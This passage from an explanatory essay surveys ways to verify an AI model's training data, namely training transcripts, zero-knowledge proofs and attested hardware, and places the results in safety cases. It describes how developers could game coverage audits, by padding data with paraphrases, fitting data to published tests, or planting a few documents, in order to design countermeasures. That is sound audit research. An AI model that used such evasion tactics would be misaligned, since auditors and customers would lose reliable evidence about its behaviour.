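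This suits coverage because the shop can prove a minimum by producing the examples. The auditor picks a cell, and the shop reveals 36 conversations from it. A random sample would be much less efficient, because those 36 conversations are 0.09% of the data, so a random thousand would contain about one of them. Random samples are better for checking proportions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring large training runs, would use them to establish how the training data are distributed, with the check run on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

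A commitment proves that the data exist, but not that anyone trained a model on them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) adds a ledger that links fingerprints of the data to fingerprints of the model. An auditor can detect tampering with the ledger, but can't tell from it whether the training took place as recorded.

**Training transcripts.** Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem of "proof of training data", in which a developer has to convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then has three tools:

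1. A model temporarily fits the text it has just trained on unusually well. The verifier checks whether each saved copy shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it.
2. A fingerprint of the whole dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item would scramble the order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same saved copies.
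3. Where something looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that stretch of training and compares the weights.

The verifier sees everything, so this method keeps data private only from the public. It would also miss small changes, such as 250 planted documents or a developer skipping the 36 examples in one cell. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until training is under way.

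*OVIG* (2026), a later scheme that repeats parts of the training, chooses those parts at random after the developer has committed to its records. If a developer had faked 1% of its records, 20 random checks would have an 18% chance of hitting a fake. The scheme doesn't keep data private during a dispute.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage audit that uses these proofs. The developer first commits to the data and the weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function they choose, which could be a count of cells.

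The obstacle is the money and time that proofs take. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reports that proving the training of one small image classifier this way cost $2,417. For language models, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports two to four minutes of proving per training step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, 10,000 steps would take about three weeks, and those steps adjust only a small add-on to a fixed model. If the same ratio held for pre-training, proving a month-long run would occupy the same hardware for more than 80 years.

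One way to avoid most of that computation is to prove less. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a dataset, and a proof that takes under a second to produce links a model's answers to that dataset. The proof doesn't check the individual training steps, so it offers a statistical guarantee that the model was trained on the data.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test results, without proving anything about its training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test items, and the developer proves how the committed model scores on them. This would let an auditor check performance in each cell without seeing the weights, and the developer couldn't substitute a better model for the test. At the speed the paper reports for a 13-billion-parameter model, the 45,360 tests would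 take 69 days on one chip, or 17 hours on 100. However, the paper's standard score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, which is little evidence of how an agent would perform when it takes 20 actions in a row.

**Attested hardware.** Some recent chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program that ran. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) first proposed similar proofs about the properties of a training set, using cryptography, so that a developer could show that its data reflect a population's diversity without revealing the data.

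*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models on protected Intel and Nvidia chips. Its signed statements include fingerprints of the data, the training settings and the finished model. They can also attest to how an attribute is distributed across a dataset. Adding a new property takes only a new measuring script, and the shop could write one that counts its 270 cells.

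This is currently the most practical way to prove use, but it requires trust in the chip makers. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not address physical attacks on the hardware, and they leave training across many machines to future work, though the largest models need it. On older machines, only the main processor has a protected area, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside it is often impractical.

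| Method | Largest test reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | 124 million parameters, 8.8 billion tokens | 1.3% of the training compute, plus any repeated stretches |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters, small add-on only | About 1,000 times the training step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of test results | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per 512 tokens, for the operations covered |
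| Attested hardware, full training | 124 million parameters | Up to 5.6% of total time |
| Attested hardware, fine-tuning | 8 billion parameters | Up to 2.3% of total time |

The last two rows don't include the slowdown from running in protected mode itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed training on eight newer Nvidia chips by 10–13%. They work for a company in the field, measured a single machine, and didn't test whether the protection holds. The relative slowdown can be larger for counting than for training, because counting does so little work per item. When Chantasantitam and colleagues measured an attribute across a large collection of books stored on disk, attestation raised the time from 332 minutes to 577.

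### Why proof of use isn't enough

The shop could use any of these methods to prove that it trained its agent on 36 conversations in every cell. If staff in those conversations had wrongly told customers that their guarantees had expired, the proof would still be valid, and the agent would have learned to mislead people. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* acknowledges that a complete audit must also establish that the input data are valid and that the developer prepared them correctly.

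Labels need the same scrutiny, because wrong labels make the count wrong even if the counting is proved correct. The labelling program can also run inside the protected hardware, so that the auditor knows exactly which program produced the labels and can measure its error on a separate sample. Only testing the agent can show whether correct, well-labelled data lead to good behaviour.

### The claim's place in a safety case

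A coverage claim is one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) divides a safety case for AI into modules on ethics, the whole system and the models inside it. For a model with a specific purpose, a key part of the model module is the justification of the training and test data. For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to break the model.

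The refund agent needs both kinds of module, the first for the shop's coverage claim and the second for the developer's evidence about the purchased model.

Within the first module, the argument should run from a hazard to the data. One of the examples that Habli and colleagues give is a satellite that looks for wildfires. The hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the service must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures. For the shop, the steps might be:

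1. Hazard: the shop keeps selling a blender that burns people.
2. Safety requirement: the agent passes at least 99% of messages about injuries to staff.
3. Data requirement: at least 36 training conversations about injuries for each type of product.
4. Test: 299 new messages about injuries, all passed to staff, which gives 95% confidence in the 99%.

An inspector who doubts the figure of 36 can now see what it is for. Someone also has to justify the first step, because the shop may have missed other hazards. Habli and colleagues attach a separate "confidence argument" here to explain how the engineers found, reviewed and updated their scenarios. The form's entries on the list's source and on the remainder belong in that argument.

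When the shop fills in the form also matters. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for the most advanced AI models because developers tend to write them after building the model, to justify its release. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. If the shop fills in the form before it collects data, it can still find the missing conversations, but by the week before launch it can only report the gaps.

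### When developers fill boxes

Safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and note that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Published thresholds could make this problem worse. The shop's 27 failing cells need at most 972 more conversations, and a language model could write them in an afternoon by producing 36 variations on one conversation for each cell. Coverage would reach 100%, but the agent would have learned almost nothing. The agent might even perform worse, as a digit-reading network did when researchers added a few images just to fill gaps. A developer could also write training examples that resemble the auditor's published tests, which would raise the test score without making the agent more useful.

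The best protection against that second trick is to keep the test items hidden. The auditor publishes the attributes and thresholds but chooses the items only after the developer has committed to a model. Each item works only once, because the developer sees it during the test. Keeping the choice hidden also helps when the auditor checks the data. If the shop had padded 27 of its 270 cells, an auditor who read the conversations in 30 cells picked at random would have more than a 96% chance of reading at least one padded cell.

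The auditor would still have to recognise the padding, so the labelling should be independent. Labellers who don't work for the shop and don't know the threshold have no motive to count 36 paraphrases as 36 conversations. Checking 1,000 conversations at a minute each takes about 17 hours, so this needn't be expensive. Who pays does matter, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and set their own measures instead of only confirming those the company picked.

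Changing the list every year to reflect new incidents and new kinds of request prevents developers from preparing for the same cells indefinitely, but it also makes this year's 90% incomparable with last year's. To allow comparison, an auditor can keep a fixed core of cells and report the new ones separately.

Even with these precautions, a count of filled cells remains fairly easy to game. The estimated remainder is harder to game if someone independent does the sorting, because it will be tested on messages that customers write next month. Keeping the thresholds secret would prevent some gaming, but customers and regulators would again be unable to check a claim that the data "cover all relevant situations."
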